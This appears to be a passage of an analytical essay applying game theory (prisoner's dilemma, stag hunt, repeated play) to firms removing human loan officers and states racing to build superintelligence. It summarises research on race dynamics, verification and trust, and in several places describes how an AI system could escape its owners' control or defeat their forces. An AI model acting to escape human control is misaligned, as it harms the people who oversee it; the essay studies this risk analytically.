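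So far there is little sign of job losses on the scale the trap requires. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found a largely stable American labour market in April. Fortune mentions one exception, workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, whose employment had fallen 16% relative to others since late 2022. AI may not be the whole cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that the decline began when AI was still very limited, and that higher interest rates, over-hiring in the pandemic and remote work may have contributed.

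When the payments company Block laid off nearly half its staff in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would do something similar within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), saying that Block was not representative of American business and had other options. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it is already causing a crisis. For evidence, they would look for profits falling across an industry while it lays off large numbers of people.

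### From jobs to decisions

The same arithmetic applies to losses other than wages. Suppose all lenders pay equally into a fund that compensates people harmed by bad lending decisions. If a lender saves 0.2 by letting the AI decide an application alone, and this adds 0.5 to the expected claims on the fund, the lender's own contribution rises by only 0.5/N, or 0.1 with five lenders. Each lender therefore gains by removing the officer, but all lose when everyone does so, as in the layoff example. Here s is the saving on each decision made without a human, and ℓ is the expected damage from that decision. This version assumes that officers would prevent the damage, that the damage adds up across decisions, and that lenders split it equally no matter who caused it.

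Many dangers impose the full loss on every firm instead of dividing it among them. If one lender's failures set off a panic that costs every lender 4, that lender loses 4 whether it has one rival or fifty, though the total damage to others grows with the number of rivals. The finding that fragmented industries are the most exposed therefore applies to a compensation fund but not to a catastrophe in which every firm bears the full loss.

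If a lender wrongly rejects a creditworthy bakery and pays nothing for the mistake, the bakery's loss doesn't reduce any lender's profits. Even a perfect agreement among all the lenders would leave out this harm to borrowers, much as the firms' cooperative share leaves out the wages of the people they lay off.

The model is also about jobs rather than human control. A lender that keeps all its officers but has them approve whatever the AI proposes has cut no jobs, so it would owe nothing under an automation tax based on payroll. A lender that dismisses half its officers and has the rest study every large loan carefully would pay the tax. To protect human control, a government would have to tax decisions that no human really made. These are harder to count than jobs, since most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported human decisions.

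## The stag hunt: when restraint pays if others restrain too

In the layoff model, each firm gains from automating because the AI works as intended and rivals bear most of the damage. But automating can also go badly for the firm that does it. If Lender A dismissed its officers and its AI system missed a new kind of fraud, A could go bankrupt soon after winning most of the market. A more powerful system might act in ways nobody intended, and its owner might be unable to stop it. If this danger is large enough, even a selfish player does worse by automating alone than by showing restraint alongside its rival.

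The game is then a stag hunt if a player can't protect itself from a rival's system by keeping its own humans in charge, as in the RAND model. If it can, the game is a harmony game.

### Why the winner might regret winning

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about states that might race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

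A race could start a war. A government that expected its nuclear deterrent to become useless would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finished its AI project. The project would be so large that it would be hard to hide. If the government could steal the research, it would have less reason to attack, but its rival would lose the lead.

The winner could also lose control of its own system. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat those of the country that built it. To get that far ahead of rival systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A race would shorten that time further.

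Even if the system obeyed its owners, there might be very few of them. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that supporters of the race want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China would each rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The argument works well against people who describe superintelligence as an all-conquering weapon and then treat it as an ordinary one. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they show that the danger grows with the prize, but not that it outweighs the prize.

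The choice Katzke and Futerman describe is between building a system and not building it. To apply it to human control, we have to assume that the advantage comes from letting the system act without a human's approval, and that a human who actually made the decisions would keep the system in check. Katzke and Futerman come close to the first assumption when they write that acting autonomously is a key part of such a system's military potential.

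Katja Grace (2026) argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the person going fast. The fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the enemies' hurry is a poor reason to pull in the biggest horse.

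The soldiers in the Trojan horse attacked only the city that let them in. A city that left its horse outside would be safe, so the analogy fits a harmony game better than a stag hunt. An AI system that escaped everyone's control would be more like a horse whose soldiers went on to attack neighbouring cities.

### How likely disaster has to be

We can work out how likely a disaster must be before automating alone stops paying. Let W be the value of winning and D the loss in a disaster, both compared with a world in which everyone restrains, which counts as zero. Let p be the chance that the winner's system causes the disaster. A player that automates alone is sure to come first, so it expects

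(1 − p)W − pD.

This is below zero when

p > W/(W + D).

Above this threshold, restraint is the best reply to a restrained rival, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A player can therefore believe that automating will probably go well and still prefer not to do it alone.

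This calculation comes from the debate about whether to build superintelligence. It applies to the lenders only if dismissing the officers both wins the market and creates the chance of ruin. If the officers would have missed half of the dangerous errors anyway, dismissing them adds only about half of that risk, and restraint is harder to justify.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a player that automates alone doesn't lose the race. Fear of a rival's victory therefore isn't enough to show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But how bad losing would be matters a great deal once the player suspects that its rival will automate.

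### The case for racing

A supporter of racing can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good but has only a 5% chance of happening, automating alone yields 0.95W − 0.45W, a gain of half the prize, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The prize may also be larger than cautious people assume, because the winner might be able to shape the long-term future according to its own values. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, mentions the more personal motive that if advanced AI could greatly extend human life, a delay might deprive people alive today of the chance to benefit. W also depends on how well things would go under restraint, so someone who expects a world without advanced AI to suffer other catastrophes will put W higher.

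Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made another argument for racing in 2024. He wanted the US to stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. In the formula, this means that p depends on who wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the plan works only if China doesn't attack first, and then either accepts American safety rules or gives way to force without excessive harm. It also requires an American government that would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

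Many people who defend racing say that if their side doesn't build the technology, the other side will. This is weaker than the claim that racing is dominant, because it only gives a reason for fear (P − S), which is also present in a stag hunt. To show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to argue that their side should race even if the other side didn't.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear can make racing look rational. The US thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It builds because a 10% risk of the worst outcome is better than a 20% risk. This is a stag hunt because the US would hold back if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

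Working on safety can be the best reply even to a rival who is certain to race. In one of Grace's models from 2022, two players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each player's safety work also makes the other's system safer. The rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other player does best to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this raises the rival's system to half its maximum safety. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good, but better than the intuitions behind racing.

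The result depends on how much of the safety work helps the rival. Officers at Lender A don't read Lender B's applications, so their work doesn't make B safer unless A shares what they learn, for example by publishing descriptions of new kinds of fraud.

### How confident a player must be

Both lenders may automate even if they both prefer mutual restraint and know it. Suppose A, in the high-harm example, thinks B is equally likely to restrain or to automate. A then expects 2.8 from restraining (the average of 6 and −0.4) and 3.2 from automating (the average of 4.4 and 2). Automating is therefore risk-dominant, even though each lender gets three times as much from mutual restraint as from mutual automation.

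The confidence that a player needs depends on the two ways it could go wrong. Restraining against an automated rival costs it P − S, and automating against a restrained rival costs it R − T. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains is above

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

In the high-harm example, the confidence needed is 2.4/(2.4 + 1.6), or 60%. It also equals the racing gain divided by the shared harm, 2.4/4. A larger shared harm reduces the confidence needed but not the fear. If the harm were 24 instead of 4, 10% would be enough.

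Published examples of the stag hunt differ widely on this point. Grace's 2022 essay gives two players ten units each and lets them spend one unit to build AI. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, and otherwise a lone builder takes the other's ten. Katzke and Futerman give a table of payoffs without deriving them. The table matches their definition of a trust dilemma only if the second number in each cell is the payoff for the player choosing the row, which the figures below assume.

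| Example | Both restrain (R) | Automates alone (T) | Both automate (P) | Restrains alone (S) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| High-harm example | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 | 60% |
| Grace | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | 80% |

All these numbers are invented, so we can't use them to work out how much trust real rivals need. But they do show that we can't infer much about whether restraint is likely just from knowing that a situation is a stag hunt. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state should hold back unless it is almost sure that the other will race, while Grace's players should build unless they have strong reason to trust each other.

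Katzke and Futerman write that the confidence needed falls as the gap between the good and bad equilibria widens, but that depends on what widens it. Suppose each automated lender in the high-harm example also did 10 units of damage to its rival but none to itself. P would fall to −8 and S to −10.4, so the gap would grow from 4 to 14, but a lender would still need 60% confidence. The confidence needed falls when automating becomes more dangerous to the player that does it, whereas added danger only to the rival widens the gap without making restraint more attractive.

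Mutual restraint is a fragile equilibrium when the chance of disaster is only just high enough to sustain it. Suppose losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and disaster is nine times as bad as losing. Suppose also that if both players automate, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is the same as when only one does. If the chance of disaster is 11%, restraint is the better choice only for a player who is at least 90% confident that its rival will also hold back. The required confidence falls to 44% if the chance of disaster is 20%.

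If losing to the rival were as bad as the disaster itself, the 44% would rise to 80%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this dread of a rival's victory from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

Having more rivals also makes restraint harder. Suppose a lender has five rivals, each 90% likely to keep its officers, and they decide independently. The chance that all five keep them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If one automated rival would do as much harm and take as much of the market as in the high-harm example, this is just short of the 60% needed, so the lender would automate even though it trusted each rival. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all five were following the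 same law or had learned from the same scandal, they might nearly always make the same choice, and the chance that all five keep their officers could be close to 90%.

### Why partners doubt each other

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on relations between states, gives several reasons to fear that a hunter will abandon the stag, even though sharing it is every hunter's favourite outcome. A hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might think that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing these suspicions makes things worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to leave.

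States have further reasons for doubt. A government cannot bind its successors, so a partner that is content today may want something else in ten years. States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

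The lenders could run into a similar problem. Lender A might build a system that can work without its officers, intending to use it only if B automates. B would then see that A could automate overnight, and might build such a system too. Both precautions would be sensible, but they would leave each lender less sure that the other would keep relying on its officers.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A player that can survive being exploited for a while can wait and see what the others do. If loyal customers raised the payoff for restraining alone from −0.4 to 1 in the high-harm example, the confidence needed would fall from 60% to 38%. Jervis thinks cooperation is easiest when a state can survive being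 cheated but would suffer badly in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

### Checking whether a rival restrains

Neither player in a stag hunt wants to be the first to automate, so imperfect checks on a rival can work if they make each player confident enough that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks for superintelligence, because training it would probably require enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside.

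Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control agreements are so rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state's other military secrets. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that this balance is easiest to strike when military and civilian uses can be readily told apart and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but they accept that AI in general does not. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is more doubtful, judging overall that traditional arms control is a poor fit even for AGI.

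Human control, like AI in general, is probably hard to verify. A satellite photograph of a data centre cannot show whether a loan officer read the application before clicking "approve", and Lender A's records would look much the same either way. To find out, Lender B would need to see individual files and the reasons for each decision, which would also reveal A's customers and lending rules. An independent auditor could check without telling B what it saw, but it would still have to distinguish real judgement from rubber-stamping.

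Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states might trust each other once each had shown that it was reliably rational. This seems too hopeful, because mutual automation is also an equilibrium, and a rational state that expects its rival to automate will automate too. Each state has to know both that its rival is rational and that its rival expects restraint.

### Whether talk of a race causes one

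If players' choices depend on what they expect others to do, public talk can change those choices. Suppose a lender in the high-harm example is 70% sure that its rival will keep its officers, so it keeps its own. Headlines about a race to automate then cut its confidence to 50%, and it dismisses its officers. The rival sees this and does the same, which makes the headlines true. In a prisoner's dilemma, the headlines would make no difference to a player who understood the payoffs.

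In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were early to separate the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual one. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. They acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) went further and argued that the real danger for each country was that belief in the race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind.

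Rendall and colleagues apply this concern to the US and China. They cite a 2026 chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the US. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can benefit from an exaggerated threat. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race here, and note that the US has allowed exports of some advanced Nvidia chips to China under certain conditions. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold.

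These works are better evidence of who talks about a race than of the effects of that talk, because none measures how much it changes what a government or company does. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim about China to its public words and behaviour, which would reveal little about a secret programme. Warnings about a race can also be accurate, and a player that ignored a true one would end up being the only one to show restraint.

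Grace suspects that the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives, so people hold on to it even when the incentives don't fit. Jervis gives an example from 1903, when a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

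## Rivals with unequal strength or different views of the danger

So far the two lenders have been equally likely to win and have agreed about how much harm automating would do. Real rivals often differ in both respects, since one may have much better AI and one may think that warnings about the danger are exaggerated. Abraham and colleagues mention unequal payoffs and incomplete information among the complications their model leaves out. Either complication can make restraint fail even when one player would have preferred to keep to it.

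### A leader and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, model two states that want to build superintelligence. Each state either races or "pauses". A pausing state takes every precaution, so it is slower but its system is certain to be safe. A racing state is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system and ruins both states. Four other quantities matter:

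- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0, losing safely is as good as winning, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is technical uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.

Despite the name, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence. The model is therefore easier to apply to human control than a model of a real moratorium, because a lender that keeps its officers also stays in the market. To apply it, we have to assume that the officers slow the lender down and that they prevent every disaster, and the second assumption is clearly too generous.

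The model has four possible results: both states race, both pause, they face a "trust" game (a stag hunt), or the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The table shows the values of C that lead to each result, calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
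|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2. If both pause, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning. If it races alone, that chance rises to 38%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 even with the risk of ruin included. The leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51. If the leader raced too, it would get only 0.45, because the chance of ruin would rise from about 6% to 15%. So the leader keeps pausing even though the laggard races. Similarly, a large bank might keep its loan officers while a struggling newcomer dismisses its own.

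Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are evenly matched, but in their formulas this is true only of the leader. A racing state causes a disaster only if it wins, so a weak laggard takes on little risk for the chance of winning it gains. Mutual restraint therefore requires a higher C at a gap of 0.1 than at no gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a C of 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races anyway, so the leader races too.

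Other findings differ on whether laggards take more risks. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to riskier choices by human players.

### What moves the boundaries

A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. With equal states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the C needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because extra speed is worth less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas someone always builds it, so the result shows the effect of luck instead.

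The 15% has a weaker basis than it seems. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier one that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These figures concern advanced AI in general, but the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing.

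If racing carried only a 5% risk but gave the same speed advantage, two equal states would need a C of 6.8 instead of 1.6 for mutual restraint to be stable. The paper's formulas would give 2.9, because they use one number for both the risk of racing and its speed advantage. They therefore assume that a state that thinks racing is less dangerous also thinks it is less useful, which need not be true.

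Roussel and colleagues get the trust game and subversion partly by limiting states to two choices, racing or pausing, and partly by letting ruin be worse than losing to the rival. They defend the limit as closer to how governments decide, but they expect that a third option, continuing with more caution, might sometimes be best.

Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but they don't claim that a pause is coming. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI about the paper, current investment suggests that the major powers still think racing does them more good than harm. The evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists largely of open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern but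 not how a government would weigh that concern against winning the race.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

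The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 2. Giving up all safety is then worth as much as a capability gain of 1, half the range.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
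| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can increase it too. If everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay careful, and a weak, reckless team wins only when all the others are also weak. This is less likely when there are many teams, so adding teams can make this kind of race safer if capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

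In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and got a less gloomy result about knowing rivals' capabilities. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut corners. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very "decisive", meaning that a small lead nearly settles it. In their main example, private knowledge becomes safer once a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning.

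Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built missiles quickly. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the US had 40. Better information might have prevented that race, but the public launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the American space programme by showing that the Soviet Union was a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

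For two rivals in a stag hunt, evidence that the other is keeping its humans in charge makes restraint easier, but evidence of how good the other's AI is may make it harder. An auditor who checks whether Lender A's officers really make the decisions should therefore avoid telling Lender B how well A's system would perform without them. Total secrecy can also make restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose new systems stay hidden from rivals for a while, and finds that a longer delay makes breaking ranks more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

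Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. The lenders are in this position if both stay in business, since the slower one can also make bad loans.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

Suppose Lender A expects a shared harm of 4, Lender B expects a shared harm of 1, and each knows the other's view. A then expects the payoffs in the high-harm example, and B expects those in the low-harm one.

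| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's view of its own payoffs (c = 4) | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Lender B's view of its own payoffs (c = 1) | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |

Lender B gains by automating whether or not lender A does, which rules out mutual restraint. A would keep its officers if B kept its own, but it knows that B won't. A can get 2 by automating or −0.4 by keeping its officers, so it automates too.

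Both lenders would still prefer mutual restraint, which each values at 6. B might therefore welcome a rule that bound them both, even though it thinks A is worrying too much. A promise from A wouldn't be enough, because B would gain 1.4 by automating even if it were sure A would keep its officers.

If A is right about the harm, B is wrong to expect 7.4 from automating alone. It would get 4.4, which is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. Evidence could therefore help, even if it didn't persuade B of A's whole estimate, because B would no longer be tempted to automate alone once it expected a harm above 2.4. But if B's estimate rose only to 3, it would still automate unless it was at least 80% confident that A would restrain.

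Restraint can also fail when the lenders only suspect that they disagree. Suppose both expect a harm of 4, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other expects a harm of 1 and will therefore automate. Each needs to be 60% confident in the other's restraint to hold back, so both automate.

Rivals may also disagree about whose system is dangerous. Tan points out that players who invest different amounts in safety research would face different risks. Suppose each lender thinks its own system would cause a harm of 1 and its rival's a harm of 4, with no extra harm if both automate. Each expects 7.4 from automating alone, 6 from mutual restraint, 2 from mutual automation and −0.4 from restraining alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each lender is very worried about the other automating.

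Differences in how much players care about avoiding a disaster have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, in response to its rival's corner-cutting.

### Many players and the least cautious one

With more players, it is more likely that at least one of them will badly underrate the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all but may misjudge whether the step is a good idea. If the step is harmful and each member has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is

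1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten lenders each have a 10% chance of underrating the danger and automating by mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty lenders, it is 88%. Rendall and colleagues apply the same idea to AI developers, noting that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

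Lenders are in a worse situation than the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model, because lenders have a selfish reason to act. If one lender automated, and did as much harm and took as much business as in the high-harm example, the nine others would have reason to automate too, including those that judged the danger correctly. Lenders' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since those that relied on the same report would probably all be right or all be wrong.

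Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person inclined to act when nobody else has should demand a more favourable estimate before going ahead, because the others' restraint is some evidence that they know something worrying. Another remedy is to vote. In the example of the ten lenders, a majority would underrate the danger less than once in 5,000 times. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February. But a lender that expects to profit from automating has less reason to defer to the others, so a vote among lenders would probably need enforcement.

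There is also a case for letting individuals go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. If automating loans turned out to be safe, the first lender to try it would have given the others useful information. Requiring everyone's consent would give the most fearful lender a veto, which Bostrom and colleagues count as the same problem in reverse.

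## Repeated play, penalties and conditional promises

So far, each lender has made a single, permanent choice. In practice, the lenders would compete every quarter, and either could dismiss its officers or rehire them at any time. A lender thinking of automating would therefore have to consider its rival's response. That can be enough to keep both from automating, even if each quarter taken alone is a prisoner's dilemma.

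### The threat to automate for good

Suppose the lenders play the low-harm example every quarter, with no known end, and both follow a strategy called grim trigger: each keeps its officers until either lender automates, then automates for good. While both keep their officers, each gets 6 every quarter. If one automates first, it gets 7.4 that quarter but 5 in every later quarter, because its rival then automates too.

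The better choice depends on how much the lender cares about later quarters. Let δ be the weight on the future, so that a payoff next quarter counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two quarters away counts δ² times as much. Restraint is then worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking ranks is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the low-harm example, the threshold weight is 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. With a weight of 0.9, restraint is worth 60 and breaking ranks is worth 52.4. At 0.5, restraint is worth 12 and breaking ranks is worth 12.4, so the lender automates.

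The threat is credible because automating is the best reply to a rival that will automate from now on. The threat also gets stronger as mutual automation gets worse. If P, the payoff from mutual automation, fell from 5 to 4, automating would still be dominant in a single round, but the required weight in the repeated game would fall from 0.58 to 0.41.

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more on average than it could guarantee itself. Mutual restraint is one such pattern, but repetition doesn't guarantee it, because automating in every quarter is still an equilibrium.

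The threat of punishment fails if both sides know when the game will end, as Abraham and colleagues note. If both lenders knew that they would leave the market after twenty quarters, neither could punish the other after the twentieth, so both would automate in that quarter. Neither would then have anything to lose by automating in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first.

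*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt. The paper is about whether AI companies invest enough in safety, but the lenders' payoffs follow the same pattern. Suppose each lender chooses at the start between grim trigger and always automating, and the weight on the future is 0.8. The table gives their average payoffs per quarter, with later quarters weighted less.

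| | B follows grim trigger | B always automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 6, 6 | 4.52, 5.48 |
| **A always automates** | 5.48, 4.52 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt, in which a lender does better with grim trigger if it is more than 48% confident that its rival will also play it. If the weight on future payoffs is 0.9, the threshold is 24%, so a more patient lender needs less confidence in its rival to choose restraint.

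Grim trigger is harsh because one mistaken accusation ends restraint forever. For this reason, Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness. The lenders could instead punish a breach by automating for two quarters and then bringing their officers back. That would deter a breach if the weight on the future were at least 0.78. Punishing for one quarter would never be enough, because the offender would gain 1.4 by breaking ranks and lose at most 1 from the punishment.

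Firms can use the same threats to keep prices high. Askell and colleagues point out that customers often benefit when companies don't cooperate with each other, as in a price war, and that antitrust law exists partly to prevent collusion. An agreement between lenders to keep taking two days over each application would help borrowers only if the officers used the time to catch mistakes.

### When the rival doesn't notice

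Lender B can respond only to what it sees. If A automates and B doesn't notice for k quarters, A gets 7.4 in each of them before its payoff drops to 5. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If automating goes unnoticed for four quarters, the required weight rises from 0.58 to 0.87. After twelve quarters it is 0.96.

Such delays are plausible because taking a person out of a software process may mean changing only one setting. Applications still arrive through the same website, and the officers may still be at their desks. If A's replies started coming in a minute, B would probably guess why. But if they came the same afternoon, B might not be able to tell whether A had better tools or its officers were approving files they hadn't read. A could also restore the human step before an inspection. B might have to wait for A's loans to go bad, which takes months, and loans can go bad for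 other reasons.

Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis assumes companies can tell whether others are keeping an agreement. If the agreement is vague, there may be no clear breach to respond to. They also mention that some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on them.

Delay does more damage when a player keeps the lead it gained in secret. In the lenders' game, A's advantage disappears as soon as B automates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI firms can "pace" their work, advancing no faster than safety research does, but a firm that secretly races ahead keeps its lead even after its rival responds. This applies to human control only if keeping people in charge holds a firm to a safe pace and removing them lets it build a lasting lead.

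The paper finds that a form of grim trigger works at intermediate levels of danger, but only if firms notice a breach soon enough. If the danger is too low, pacing fails however quickly they notice. If it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm does no better by racing, even against a rival that keeps pacing and never retaliates. We calculated the longest tolerable delay using one of the paper's illustrative sets of values and assuming a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 per unit of time makes the tolerable delay about seven times as long, and at 1 there is no limit.

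### A race that someone can win

A player's threat to automate later has no force if the player will have no chance to carry it out. The winner of a race to superintelligence might be so far ahead that the loser could do nothing about a broken promise.

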